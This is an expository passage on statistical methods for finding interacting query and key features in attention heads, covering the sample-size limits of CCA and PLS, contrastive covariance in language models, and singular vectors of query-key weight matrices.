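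A real correlation above the threshold shows up in the sample as (1 − c)ρ + c/ρ, which is always too high. Bykhovskaya and Gorin worked out how far the corresponding directions are from the truth. They measure the angle between the true scores and the estimated scores, because the angle between the directions themselves would change with the units of each coordinate. With equal dimensions and t = n/d_head − 1, their formula is

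sin²θ = (1 − ρ²)t / (ρ²t² − 1).

For 128 dimensions a side and 3,000 samples, the formulas give the following.

| True correlation | Largest sample correlation | Angle between true and estimated scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | Near 90° (expected, not proved) |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 56° |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 43° |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 22° |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 6° |

The sample correlation barely changes over the range where the estimated directions go from useless to passable. Here the sample correlation is 0.43, but the true correlation is 0.3, and the estimated scores correlate with the true ones at only 0.73. A researcher who sees only the 0.43 might conclude that the method has found a moderate interaction and located it well. At a true correlation of 0.3, reducing the angle between the estimated and true directions to 10 degrees would take about 43,000 samples.

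Bykhovskaya and Gorin expect the estimated scores to be almost perpendicular to the true ones when correlations are below the threshold. They base this on related matrix models and simulations, and say they have not proved it.

An analyst can also use the formulas to estimate the error from a sample, by checking whether the largest sample correlation exceeds the ceiling, solving for the true correlation, and then computing the angle. Bykhovskaya and Gorin recommend doing this routinely. They tested the prediction on simulated data with 1,000 variables on one side, 1,500 on the other, 8,000 samples and a true correlation of 0.7. The predicted angles were 25.2 and 28.4 degrees. One simulation with uniformly distributed noise gave 25.4 and 29.6, and one with heavy-tailed noise gave 25.9 and 29.8. The errors were this large despite the strong correlation and thousands of samples because there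 were only a few times as many samples as dimensions.

Bao and colleagues assume Gaussian data, which activations need not resemble. *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors with finite rank correlations* (Ma and Yang, 2022) proves that the same threshold holds without Gaussian data for a signal-plus-noise model, as long as the tails are not too heavy (roughly, the fourth moments are finite). All three papers assume that only a small, fixed number of true correlations are nonzero. A head with dozens of interactions in 128 dimensions would fit that assumption poorly. The formulas are also limits for large dimensions, and individual samples scatter around them. Most importantly, the basic theorems require independent samples, which token pairs often are not.

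### When PLS directions carry information

PLS doesn't whiten, so its threshold depends on how much the signal varies as well as on how strongly it correlates. Mergny and Zdeborová analyse a model in which each side consists of noise, with equal variance in every direction, plus a hidden signal along one direction. The two hidden signals have correlation ρ. Let s be the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise in any one direction, and let it be the same on both sides. With α = n/d_head and τ = 2/(α + √(α² + 8α)), their condition for PLS to find the directions reduces to

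s > 1 / (α(τ + |ρ|√(τ(1 + τ)))).

They prove that the overlap between the PLS directions and the true ones tends to zero below this value. The next table gives the required strength for PLS, CCA, and separate principal component analyses of the queries and the keys, with 128 dimensions a side and 3,000 samples.

| Correlation of the hidden signals | PLS | CCA | Separate PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
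| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 2.4 | 0.21 |

PLS needs less signal than CCA in every row, and Mergny and Zdeborová prove that this holds throughout their model whenever the dimensions of the two sides add up to less than the number of samples. The proof relies on the noise having equal variance in all directions, so CCA's whitening has no imbalance to correct and adds error from estimating two covariance matrices. The proof doesn't apply if a head's queries vary far more in some directions than in others for reasons unrelated to the keys.

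PLS can do worse than running PCA separately on each side. When the hidden signals correlate at 0.5, a strength of 0.25 on both sides is enough for the separate PCAs to find both directions, but too little for PLS to find either. In this symmetric case, PLS has the advantage only if the correlation exceeds about 0.82. It does better when one side has a strong signal and the other a weak one, because the strong signal can make the weak direction detectable if the two are strongly correlated. Even when PLS, CCA and separate PCAs all fail, the data can still contain enough information to find the directions. The best possible estimator, which combines the cross-covariance with the covariances within each side, succeeds in some of these cases.

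In the same model, PLS can find a direction that takes part in no interaction. Suppose one query direction has six times the variance of every other, and the queries are unrelated to the keys. With 3,000 samples, the top PLS query direction will be about 27 degrees from this high-variance direction. The key direction that PLS pairs with it will be noise.

As a result, counting the singular values that stand out from the noise in a finite sample can get even the number of interactions wrong. In the model, a single pair of weakly correlated signals can produce two outlying singular values, one driven mainly by the query side and the other by the key side. Mergny and Zdeborová simulated two hidden pairs, one with high variance and a correlation of 0.1, the other with lower variance and a correlation of 0.15. The high-variance pair produced the two largest singular values, and the more strongly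 correlated pair produced the third and fourth. An analyst who kept the top two components would have missed one interaction and counted the other twice.

*High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares* (2025) studies a related model in which each side also has its own structured components, orthogonal to the shared ones. It finds that PLS has an asymptotic advantage in detecting the shared directions, but also some counterintuitive limits on how well it reconstructs the signals.

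### Directions that repeat and are wrong

A natural way to check for sampling error is to repeat the analysis on new data and see whether the directions agree. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* (Helmer, Warrington and colleagues, 2024) shows that this check can fail badly for partial least squares (PLS). The paper focuses on brain imaging, where researchers use both PLS and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to relate hundreds of brain measurements to hundreds of behavioural ones.

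The team first simulated data sets in which they knew the true association. Each had two groups of variables whose variances fell off as a power law, with one pair of associated directions between the groups. They set the true correlation to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and used between 2 and 64 variables in each group. For most settings, they generated 25 covariance structures and drew 100 data sets from each at every sample size. They then compared the estimated correlation, weights, scores and loadings with the true ones.

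In simulations with a true correlation of 0.3, CCA needed about 50 samples per variable, counting the variables on both sides, to detect the association 90 per cent of the time and keep every error at or below 10 per cent. Published studies typically had about five samples per variable. Bykhovskaya and Gorin's theory agrees closely with the simulations. At 50 samples per variable, with equal numbers of variables on each side, it predicts that a correlation of 0.3 will appear as 0.33, which is 10 per cent too high. By the 50-sample rule, a head with 128 dimensions on each side would need 12,800 independent samples.

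When samples were small, CCA weights estimated from different samples had almost nothing in common, so an analyst who repeated the study would notice the problem. PLS weights often agreed with one another at sample sizes where they were far from the true weights, and they resembled the first principal component of their own side. PLS loadings were even more misleading because they were extremely stable even where their errors were large.

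Suppose, for example, that a head has two query coordinates and two key coordinates, all uncorrelated except that the second query coordinate has a correlation of 0.5 with the second key coordinate. On each side, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1. The only non-zero entry of C is then 0.5, and with unlimited data PLS returns the second coordinates. In a sample of size n, the covariance between the first coordinates is off by about 10 × 10/√n, or 1.8 for 3,000 samples. This error exceeds 0.5 in magnitude in nearly four samples out of five, and PLS then returns directions close to the first coordinates. The sign of the spurious covariance varies between samples, but it always involves the same two directions. Reducing the failure rate to 5 per cent takes about 150,000 samples. CCA divides by the standard deviations, so it compares a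 spurious correlation of about 0.02 with a true one of 0.5 and easily recovers the second coordinates.

Two halves of a data set can therefore agree because they share a bias. More data corrects this bias, but the error from overlapping features, described in the previous section, persists even with unlimited data. Checking whether samples agree can't detect either problem. For PLS, a more informative check is to compare each direction with the leading principal components of its own side. If they nearly coincide, the variance within that side may fully explain the direction.

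Helmer and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They used brain scans from about 1,000 people in the Human Connectome Project and 20,000 in the UK Biobank, reduced each side to 100 principal components, and repeatedly compared non-overlapping groups of people. In the smaller data set, the CCA weights remained unstable even though a permutation test, which shuffles the pairing between the two sides, found a significant association (p = 0.001). Such a test can show that an association exists, but not which directions produce it. In the larger data set, the CCA weights from separate groups became nearly identical. PLS weights leaned towards the first principal component in both data sets.

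They also collected 100 canonical correlation analyses from 31 publications. The number of samples per variable alone accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in the reported correlations, even though the studies measured different things in different people. The reported strengths were largely a by-product of sample size.

### Replication with real brains

In *Stability test of canonical correlation analysis for studying brain‐behavior relationships*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) drew subgroups of 468 from 936 healthy adults and compared the leading CCA result across subgroups. They varied the number of imaging components, and they varied the strength of the correlation by including or leaving out a few behavioural measures. The result was stable only when there were enough people per variable and the relationship was strong enough. They confirmed this in a second data set of 700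 people.

Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*. They took 162 white-matter measures and 43 measures of cognitive performance from 40,514 UK Biobank participants, and reduced each set to 20 principal components. They fitted CCA to training samples of between 50 and 20,257 people, 100 times at each size, and tested each fit on people outside its training sample.

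With 50 people, the average correlation was 1.00 in the training data and −0.03 in the test data. The noise ceiling for 20 dimensions a side and 50 samples is already 0.98. The team had also regressed out at least 18 confounding variables, such as blood pressure and height. Each one removes a dimension from the sample, as centring does, which probably explains why the training correlation reached 1.00. Averaging 100 models fitted to parts of the same sample lowered the training correlation to 0.01, but the test correlation stayed near zero, at −0.01, so cross-validation corrected the inflated estimate without recovering any signal.

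With the largest training samples, the test correlation reached 0.33. Across all the groups studied, it did not differ reliably from zero until the sample reached 213 people, and it did not exceed the result from shuffled data until 487. The theory fits this well. With 20 dimensions on each side, the detection threshold falls from 0.36 at 173 people, the next smaller size tested, to 0.32 at 213, so it drops below 0.33 at about the size where the signal first appeared.

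Wang and colleagues conclude that about 500 people are enough, whereas Helmer and colleagues' rule would require 2,000 for 40 components and a correlation of 0.3. The two groups set different standards. With around 500 people, the strongest loadings kept their order and exceeded those from shuffled data, but the gap between training and test correlations came close to zero only with more than 1,000. A claim about an attention head usually requires knowing a direction to within a few degrees, which is a stronger result than knowing roughly which variables matter.

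The required sample size also depended on the choice of participants. A sample of 487 people with a history of psychoactive substance use gave a test correlation of 0.24, while it took 1,116 healthy participants to reach the same value. Choosing prompts that make an interaction strong should similarly reduce the required sample, but the result then applies to those prompts and not to text in general.

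### Token pairs are not independent samples

Collecting 12,800 samples is much easier with activations than with brain scans, but query-key pairs can't each be counted as a sample, because they reuse the same queries and keys. In a typical language model, each token can attend to itself and to every earlier token, so a 77-token prompt supplies 77 × 78/2 = 3,003 query-key pairs but only 77 different queries and 77 different keys. Seventy-seven vectors can't span 128 dimensions, so the sample covariance matrices have no inverse and ordinary CCA can't run. PLS would still run and return a full set of directions, and putting n = 3,003 into the threshold formulas would give a reassuring but unfounded answer.

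Using more prompts helps, but tokens from the same prompt still share a topic, a style and often the same words. Bykhovskaya and Gorin extend their theory to samples in which either the signal or the noise is dependent across observations. They leave open the case where both are dependent, which is the usual case for text. Until that case is solved, the number of separate prompts is a safer guide to the sample size than the number of pairs.

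If a researcher checks the directions by splitting the pairs at random, both halves contain the same tokens, and their directions will agree for that reason alone. Splitting by prompt avoids this. No split can measure accuracy, but simulation can estimate it. Helmer and colleagues estimated the errors of published studies by generating data of the same size with a known association and recording how far the estimates were from the true values. An analyst can do the same for an attention head by adding a known interaction to its recorded queries and keys, keeping the prompts intact, and checking whether the method finds it.

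## Contrastive covariance between queries and keys

A cross-covariance matrix mixes everything that queries and keys share, including topics and high-variance directions that are unrelated to the attention score. Lee and colleagues designed the contrastive covariance ΔC to cancel all of this except one feature that the researcher chooses. If the contrast isolates that feature, ΔC identifies the subspace in which an attention head represents it, but usually not the individual directions within that subspace.

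### How the method works

Suppose a prompt lists which object is in which box and ends by asking which box holds the jam. The method has four steps.

1. Record the query q of the last token, where the model must answer.
2. Sort the keys of the earlier tokens into those that match the query on the chosen feature (k₊) and those that don't (k₋), keeping other features the same in both groups.
3. Average the uncentred matrices qk₊ᵀ and qk₋ᵀ separately over many prompts, and subtract the second average from the first to get ΔC.
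4. Compute the SVD of ΔC and keep the top r pairs of directions, where r is the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to 99 per cent of the total. (The total is the squared Frobenius norm, which also equals the sum of the squared entries of ΔC.)

The r query directions span the feature's subspace in query space, and the r key directions span its subspace in key space.

To see why the subtraction works, suppose that each token carries two independent features with mean zero. Write z₁ and z₂ for their values in the query, z₁′ and z₂′ for their values in the key, and let

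q = A₁z₁ + A₂z₂,  k = B₁z₁′ + B₂z₂′.

The columns of A₁ and B₁ are the directions that represent the first feature's coordinates. Because the features are independent, E[qkᵀ] has one term for each of them. If the second feature behaves identically in the two groups of keys, its term cancels, which leaves

ΔC = A₁(E₊[z₁z₁′ᵀ] − E₋[z₁z₁′ᵀ])B₁ᵀ.

*PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu et al., 2026) proves a related result about differences of cross-covariance matrices. Its method pairs a token's keys under different prompts, rather than queries with keys, to make a model attend to highlighted text. If the two matrices act identically on a direction, that direction drops out of the difference, however much variance it has. The top singular directions then capture as much as possible of what remains. The proof makes no assumptions about the distribution of the data and applies equally to ΔC. However, what remains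 includes every difference between the two groups of keys, even those the researcher didn't intend.

The 99 per cent rule uses squared singular values, so it leaves out weak components. If the singular values are 10 and 1, the first accounts for 100/101 of the sum of squares, which is just over 99 per cent. The rule therefore gives a rank of one and omits a part of the feature that is a tenth as strong as the main part.

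The rule also doesn't estimate the noise. With a 128-dimensional head, coordinates of variance one, and 3,000 independent prompts that each supply one matched and one mismatched key, sampling error alone adds about 11 to the sum of squares. A single true component needs a singular value of about 33 to keep this error below 1 per cent of the total. If the component is weaker, the rule counts noise directions as part of the feature. A count of ten could therefore include noise directions, which is less of a concern when the count is one.

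### Recovered ranks in a toy model

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention models that they trained to retrieve a label called the payload. Each token in a sequence had a payload and two latent vectors, z₁ and z₂. A final token had the latent vectors of one earlier token but not its payload. To answer correctly, the attention head had to find the earlier token with the matching latent vectors and return its payload. The activations had 32 dimensions and the head had 8 or 16. The numbers of coordinates in the two latent vectors, r₁ and r₂, varied between models.

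The data were synthetic, so the correct ranks were known. The method recovered both ranks as long as the head had enough dimensions for both features (r₁ + r₂ ≤ d_head). When r₁ + r₂ exceeded d_head, the head stored the features in superposition and the recovered ranks no longer matched the correct ones.

This failure doesn't follow from the formula for ΔC alone. An eight-dimensional head can't hold twelve linearly independent directions for two six-coordinate features, but either feature could still have six, and its ΔC would then have rank six. The trained head presumably compresses each feature, making some of the feature's directions nearly dependent or too weak to count under the 99 per cent rule. So the rank measures how many directions the head uses appreciably for a feature, which may differ from the number of coordinates the feature has in the data.

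They also swapped the parts of two tokens' keys that lay in the recovered subspaces. This moved attention more than swapping the parts in random subspaces of the same dimension. The random swaps had more effect as r₁ + r₂ approached d_head, because swapping nearly all of the head's dimensions exchanges nearly the whole key.

### A subspace without axes

The toy model shows exactly what ΔC identifies. Suppose the chosen feature has r independent coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. For a matched key, z′ = z, so E[zz′ᵀ] is the identity matrix I. For a mismatched key, z′ is one of the other 2^r − 1 sign patterns. All 2^r patterns add up to zero, so the others add up to −z, and their average is −z/(2^r − 1). Therefore

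E₊[zz′ᵀ] − E₋[zz′ᵀ] = I + I/(2^r − 1) = (1 + 1/(2^r − 1)) I,

and, with A and B for the feature's query and key directions,

ΔC = (1 + 1/(2^r − 1)) ABᵀ.

The factor is 2 for one coordinate, 4/3 for two and 16/15 for four. For continuous latent vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction, an independent mismatched key contributes nothing on average, and the result is again a multiple of ABᵀ.

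As with the ordinary cross-covariance, the product ABᵀ determines the span of each set of directions but not the directions themselves. For example, if a head represents two coordinates along perpendicular axes of equal length, ΔC is 4/3 times the identity, and the SVD returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular axes. If the lengths differ, the SVD returns the true axes, provided they are perpendicular on both the query and the key side.

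Lee and colleagues nevertheless found evidence that the trained head handles the coordinates separately. They computed the matrix AᵀB, whose entry (i, j) measures how strongly coordinate i of the query interacts with coordinate j of the key in the logit. With continuous latent vectors and enough room in the head, the diagonal entries dominated, meaning that each coordinate interacted mainly with its counterpart. They concluded that the head had split the feature into independent components. They could see this only because they knew the axes from which they had generated the data.

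This evidence for a split depends on whether the diagonal entries are equal. If they are, the score is a multiple of zᵀz′, which has the same form after any rotation of the coordinates. AᵀB would look just as diagonal in the rotated axes, so the head would have no preferred axes. If the entries differ, the head weights some coordinates more than others, and we can learn something about its computation from the axes.

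### Categories and binding in language models

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. One set of tests used filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to the category the prompt asks about. They built 2,000 prompts with at least five items per category and chose the three heads that attended most to the correct items relative to the other items.

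The other tests concerned binding, which is how a model keeps track of which object goes with which box. The researchers built 3,000 prompts, each with nine objects in nine boxes, and kept the nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. They distinguished two ways a head can find the box, by order (the jam came second in the list, so choose the second box) and by lexical identity (choose the box associated with "jam").

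| Feature | Matched keys | Mismatched keys | Rank of ΔC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Items in the queried category | Items in other categories | 1 for each category |
| Order | The box in the same position as the queried object | Boxes in other positions | Usually 2 or 3 |
| Lexical identity | The box that holds the queried object | The same box in a copy of the prompt with a different object | Usually 9 or 10 |

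For the category test, they combined the directions for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries into a five-dimensional subspace. Queries and keys for the same category lined up within it. On 1,000 new prompts, they replaced the part of a key in this subspace with the corresponding part of a key from another category. Attention moved towards the new category much more than it did with random five-dimensional subspaces, but some attention stayed where it was. They infer that the head also uses features the method didn't capture.

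In the binding tests, swapping either the order part or the lexical part moved some of the attention from the correct box to a randomly chosen one. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random subspaces of the same rank had a negligible effect. Random subspaces are an easy baseline to beat, because in a head with 128 dimensions, a random five-dimensional subspace contains on average only 4 per cent of a key's squared length. The leading principal components of the keys would be a stricter baseline, especially for order, which Lee and colleagues found in the first few principal components of the queries and keys even without ΔC. But principal components alone wouldn't have shown where the lexical feature was, or how many dimensions either feature used.

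The rank of one for each category is less informative than it looks. Suppose that a property has m possible values, and let p_g be the share of prompts that ask about value g. Then

ΔC = Σ_g p_g q̄_g(k̄₊g − k̄₋g)ᵀ + W,

where q̄_g is the mean query in those prompts, k̄₊g and k̄₋g are the means of the matched and mismatched keys, and W collects the differences in covariance within each value. The sum has rank at most m. The contrast for fruits uses only prompts that ask about fruits, so m = 1, and the sum has rank one however many dimensions the head uses to represent categories. The result therefore shows that W is small, and says little about how the head represents fruits.

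The ranks for binding are more informative, because order and lexical identity take many values. With nine positions, the rank could have been as high as nine, so a rank of two or three means the head represents order compactly. For both binding features, the ranks stopped rising once the prompts included enough objects, so the number of objects tested doesn't explain the ranks.

### What the contrast leaves open

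Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher's definition of a feature may not match the unit the model uses to represent features. They give the toy model's apparent split into coordinates as an example.

The choice of mismatched keys also matters. Fruits are the only plants among the five categories in the subspace, so a head that looked for plants would produce a clear ΔC in the fruit contrast, and swapping keys within the recovered subspace would move attention as expected. The researcher would then mistake a plant feature for a fruit feature. Adding vegetables and trees to the mismatched items would distinguish the two, but the researcher has to think of the plant explanation first.

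A contrast can also change a second property by accident. Suppose that the matched keys share this property with the query with probability p₊, and the mismatched keys with probability p₋. If it has s independent sign coordinates, ΔC gains the term

(p₊ − p₋)(1 + 1/(2^s − 1)) A₂B₂ᵀ.

This vanishes only if the two groups are balanced. A small imbalance can have a large effect when the head represents the second property strongly. For example, suppose each property has one coordinate and the two properties' directions are perpendicular. Suppose also that the product of the lengths of the query and key directions is 1 for the intended feature and 10 for the other. If p₊ is 0.6 and p₋ is 0.4, the singular values are 2 for the intended feature and 4 for the accidental one. The leading pair of directions then belongs to the wrong property, and the 99 per cent rule keeps both pairs. Using more prompts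 doesn't correct the imbalance, because it comes from the design.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much such an imbalance harms activation steering, rather than the analysis of attention heads. Activation steering adds a direction to a model's activations to make it write about a chosen concept. For ten concepts, they compared a training set with a natural mix of topics to one in which about 90 per cent of the examples came from a single group of topics. With the skewed set, the direction they got by subtracting means had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction explicitly brought the score to 0.583.

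Another correction requires no topic labels. It keeps directions in which examples of the target concept vary a lot and examples of other concepts vary little. It scored 0.543, with a cosine similarity to the topic of only 0.071. The correction depends on examples of the other concepts also varying along the unwanted direction. If a topic appeared only with the target concept, the method would not remove it.

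The order contrast in Llama has this kind of problem. The box in the matching position also holds the queried object, so a key matches the query in lexical identity exactly when it matches in order. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by asking about the same object in every prompt. But ΔC isn't centred, so a constant difference doesn't cancel. If the object is always jam, and keys for the jam's box differ on average from keys for other boxes, ΔC still contains a rank-one term, the outer product of the mean query and this difference. One of the two or three order dimensions could therefore be lexical.

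Centring the queries would remove this term, but it would also remove the sum that produces the category results, since each category contrast uses a single queried category. The intervention on order is better evidence. The order subspace still moved attention on test prompts that asked about objects that weren't queried when the researchers computed ΔC, which a direction specific to jam couldn't explain.

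In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that the nine models they studied combine order and lexical identity with a third, reflexive mechanism, which is a direct pointer to the answer. The matched box in the order contrast is always the answer, so it matches on this pointer too. Asking about the same object doesn't fix this, because the answer still changes from prompt to prompt. The lexical contrast avoids the problem by comparing the same box in two versions of the prompt.

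The same work found that as the number of objects grows, order becomes noisy and unreliable in middle positions. A single ΔC for nine positions averages the middle positions together with the others. Separate contrasts for the first, middle and last positions would show whether the head uses the same subspace for all of them.

### How much of the score the features explain

Lee and colleagues use the order and lexical subspaces to split the attention logit into order, lexical and unexplained contributions. They project the query onto the order subspace, subtract that projection, and project the remainder onto the lexical subspace. They treat whatever is left as unexplained. The dot product of each part of the query with a key, divided by √d_head, is that part's contribution to the logit, and the three contributions add up exactly to the total.

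But Lee and colleagues point out that the division depends on the order of the projections when the subspaces overlap. Suppose the order feature lies along (1, 0), the lexical feature lies along (0.6, 0.8), and the query and key are both (1, 1). Their dot product is 2.

| Projection order | Order feature | Lexical feature | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order first | 1.00 | 1.12 | −0.12 |
| Lexical first | 0.16 | 1.96 | −0.12 |

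The order feature accounts for half of the score in one calculation and 8 per cent in the other. Lee and colleagues projected onto the order subspace first because it has fewer dimensions, which is a reasonable convention but not a fact about the head. The example also leaves −0.12 unexplained, even though the two directions span the whole plane. After the second projection, part of the remainder can lie in the first subspace, so a non-zero remainder doesn't necessarily mean the head uses a third feature.

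Part of the logit in their example prompt remained unexplained. The lexical subspace contributed more than the order subspace, but they caution that this may only reflect its larger number of dimensions. In the breakdown, some of the order score also went to one wrong box and some of the lexical score to another. Attention weights alone could have hidden these errors, because the softmax shrinks small scores.

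The trace of ΔC, the sum of its diagonal entries, gives a check that doesn't depend on the order of projections. Since the trace of qkᵀ is qᵀk, the trace of ΔC is the average difference between the matched and mismatched dot products. In terms of the SVD,

E[qᵀk₊] − E[qᵀk₋] = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢᵀvᵢ.

Each pair of directions therefore contributes σᵢuᵢᵀvᵢ to the difference. A pair with a large singular value contributes nothing if its query direction is perpendicular to its key direction. Reporting these contributions alongside the singular values would distinguish features that affect the score from features that queries and keys merely share. Like the singular vectors, the individual contributions can still change with the coordinates chosen for the head, but their sum stays the same.

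### Changing the query as well as the key

In the language models, Lee and colleagues altered only keys. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, altered both queries and keys in a similar task. In each prompt, objects are placed in boxes, the contents of two boxes are swapped, and the model must say what one of those two boxes contains. They hypothesized that the model gives each box and its object a shared binding ID, and that an attention head finds the object by matching the ID in the query with the ID in the key.

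They estimated each ID's direction by averaging queries and keys with the same ID across 100 prompts with varying words. They then shifted the queries, the keys or both from one ID to the other in 300 test prompts. If the head matches IDs, shifting only one should redirect attention, and shifting both should cancel the effect. The table gives the change in the log ratio of attention to the other ID to attention to the original.

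| Shift | Gemma2-9B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.17 |
| Query | 2.66 | 0.18 |
| Keys of the box and the object | 2.08 | 1.20 |
| Query and keys | −0.12 | 0.98 |

Gemma2-9B behaved as the matching account predicts. Shifting the query multiplied the attention ratio by about 14, and shifting both the query and the keys left it roughly unchanged. Gemma3-12B showed the same pattern much more weakly. In Llama3.1-8B, shifting the query had no more effect than a random shift, and shifting both didn't cancel the effect of the keys. Attention in Llama3.2-3B also depended mainly on the keys.

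Llama 3.1-8B is one of the two models in which Lee and colleagues reported matching query and key subspaces for binding. Their results and Oh and Demberg's don't directly contradict each other, because the tasks and heads differ, and Oh and Demberg used differences of means instead of ΔC. A shift in the keys can affect the score only if the query has a component along that shift, so the Llama queries must contribute to the effect. But success with keys alone doesn't show that the corresponding query subspace works as expected. Applying the cancellation test to the subspaces from ΔC would show whether it does in the heads that Lee and colleagues studied.

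### Decomposition without a chosen contrast

As a next step, Lee and colleagues suggest decomposing the query-key space without human supervision. They expect it to be difficult to handle features with different numbers of dimensions and to distinguish components that produce the same attention pattern.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes a model's weights into subcomponents, without using a contrast. In the attention layer it examines most closely, most subcomponents span several heads, including the ones for attending to the previous token. Because ΔC is computed for one head at a time, it might return only part of an interaction that several heads share.

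Without a contrast, the researcher still has to work out what each component means. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses a language model to label the singular vectors of attention heads automatically, and warns that such tools can produce plausible explanations even for random features. With a contrast, the researcher at least specifies in advance which tokens should attract attention, so new prompts can show that prediction to be wrong. An automatic label needs the same test, on prompts that were not used to choose it.

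## Reading interacting features from the weights

An attention head's weights fix how it scores every pair of tokens, so a researcher can also look for interacting features without choosing prompts or defining a contrast. The matrix to decompose is then the query-key matrix itself:

Ω = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

This sum has at most d_head terms. Its singular vectors lie in the space of token activations, not in the smaller spaces of queries and keys. Putting it into the attention logit gives

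ℓ = (1/√d_head) Σₖ σₖ(xᵀuₖ)(vₖᵀy).

The k-th term is large only if the receiving token has a large component along uₖ and the sending token has a large component along vₖ. No term pairs uₖ with vⱼ for j ≠ k.

In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) proposed reading each (uₖ, vₖ) as a pair of interacting features. They examined 16 vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. To interpret a pair, they looked for the images that most activated both directions. In one pair, the query direction picked out an animal's face and the key direction its eyes, nose and mouth. In another, the query direction picked out a fish and the key direction the person holding it. A single head can contain unrelated pairs. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* describes a language-model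 head that earlier methods would have labelled a "Halloween head", but that also has singular vectors related to position.

This method has no sampling error, because the researcher knows the weights exactly. But the SVD still returns perpendicular directions, which may be mixtures of features.

### A head whose features are known

To find out when singular vectors coincide with features, Franco and colleagues built a toy model in which they could see the features directly. The standard version has 20 features, 10-dimensional activations and a 10-dimensional head. A token's activation is the sum of the features present in it, each multiplied by a random strength between 0 and 1.

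The model learns the feature directions and the head's weights together. One part of the loss penalises errors in reconstructing the feature strengths from the activation. The other penalises the difference between the head's attention and a target, which comes from the logits

ℓ_target = Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼaᵢbⱼ,

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the strengths of feature i in the receiving token and feature j in the sending token. The researchers choose Tᵢⱼ, the amount that this pair of features should add to the score.

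Without the attention head, the features settled into ten opposite pairs, one pair along each dimension. This arrangement is isotropic, meaning the features cover all directions equally. The team then added the head and made one pair of features matter. After training, Ω had one large singular value, with u₁ along the query feature and v₁ along the key feature. Both features had also become perpendicular to all the others.

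A larger model had 100 features, 50 dimensions and 20 interacting pairs, with target strengths from 26 to 7. All 20 pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the target strengths. In a smaller run with four pairs, the pairs aligned in order of strength, strongest first. Alignment also survived changes to the number of features, head size, number of tokens and random seed. It failed when features were so rare, present in fewer than about 4 per cent of tokens, that the two features in a pair seldom occurred together in the head's input. Alignment also occurred in a preliminary test with position-dependent rotations of queries and keys.

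### What the theorem proves

The main theorem concerns fixed features and a single interacting pair. Let f₁, f₂, … be the query features and g₁, g₂, … the key features, and define

Σ_X = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + …,  Σ_Y = g₁g₁ᵀ + g₂g₂ᵀ + …

If the head should respond only to f₁ with g₁, training leads to

Ω = α(Σ_X⁻¹f₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹g₁)ᵀ,

where α is a positive constant. This matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors are proportional to Σ_X⁻¹f₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹g₁. When the features are isotropic, Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity, so the singular vectors align exactly with f₁ and g₁.

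The formula comes more from the choice of target than from training. Ideally, fᵢᵀΩgⱼ would be 1 for the chosen pair and 0 for every other, but usually no matrix Ω can do this when there are more features than dimensions. Franco and colleagues instead build the target attention from the matrix above, which is the least-squares approximation to the ideal, so the whitened form of the singular vectors is already in the target. The proof then shows that a head trained on this target must learn the same matrix. Two sets of logits give the same softmax only if they differ by a constant, so if Ω_T is the target matrix, xᵀ(Ω − Ω_T)(y − y′) must be zero for every query token x and every two key tokens y and y′. The vectors x and y − y′ vary in all directions, so Ω = Ω_T. Attention patterns therefore determine Ω, which is a useful result about identifiability.

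When features overlap, whitening turns the singular vector away from the feature, as it does with CCA directions. Suppose only the first of the two earlier features, which are 53 degrees apart, affects the head. The singular vector is again 37 degrees from f₁, and multiplying it by Σ_X recovers f₁.

An analyst who doesn't know the features could use the covariance of the activations instead. In the theorem's setting, this covariance is proportional to Σ_X because features occur independently and equally often. In real text, features occur together, so the correction would mix f₁ with the features that accompany it.

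### Uneven features

A second theorem covers features that are nearly isotropic. Let c measure the unevenness: rescale Σ_X so that perfect isotropy would give the identity, subtract the identity, and take the largest singular value of what remains. If c is the same for queries and keys, the sine of the angle between feature and singular vector is below

τ / (1 − τ),  where τ = 4c² + 4c.

This bound reaches 1 at c ≈ 0.11 and guarantees nothing from there on. Franco and colleagues estimated c for GPT-2 using the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders as stand-ins for its features. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The estimates ranged from 10 to 55, so the theorem gives no guarantee for GPT-2, and evidence for alignment there has to come from experiments.

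For that experiment, they froze the features and trained only the head. They started with an arrangement that allows perfect alignment, stretched it along a random direction until c was as high as 50, and gave four pairs target strengths of 24, 21, 18 and 15. The mean cosine similarity between each feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75, which they describe as good alignment.

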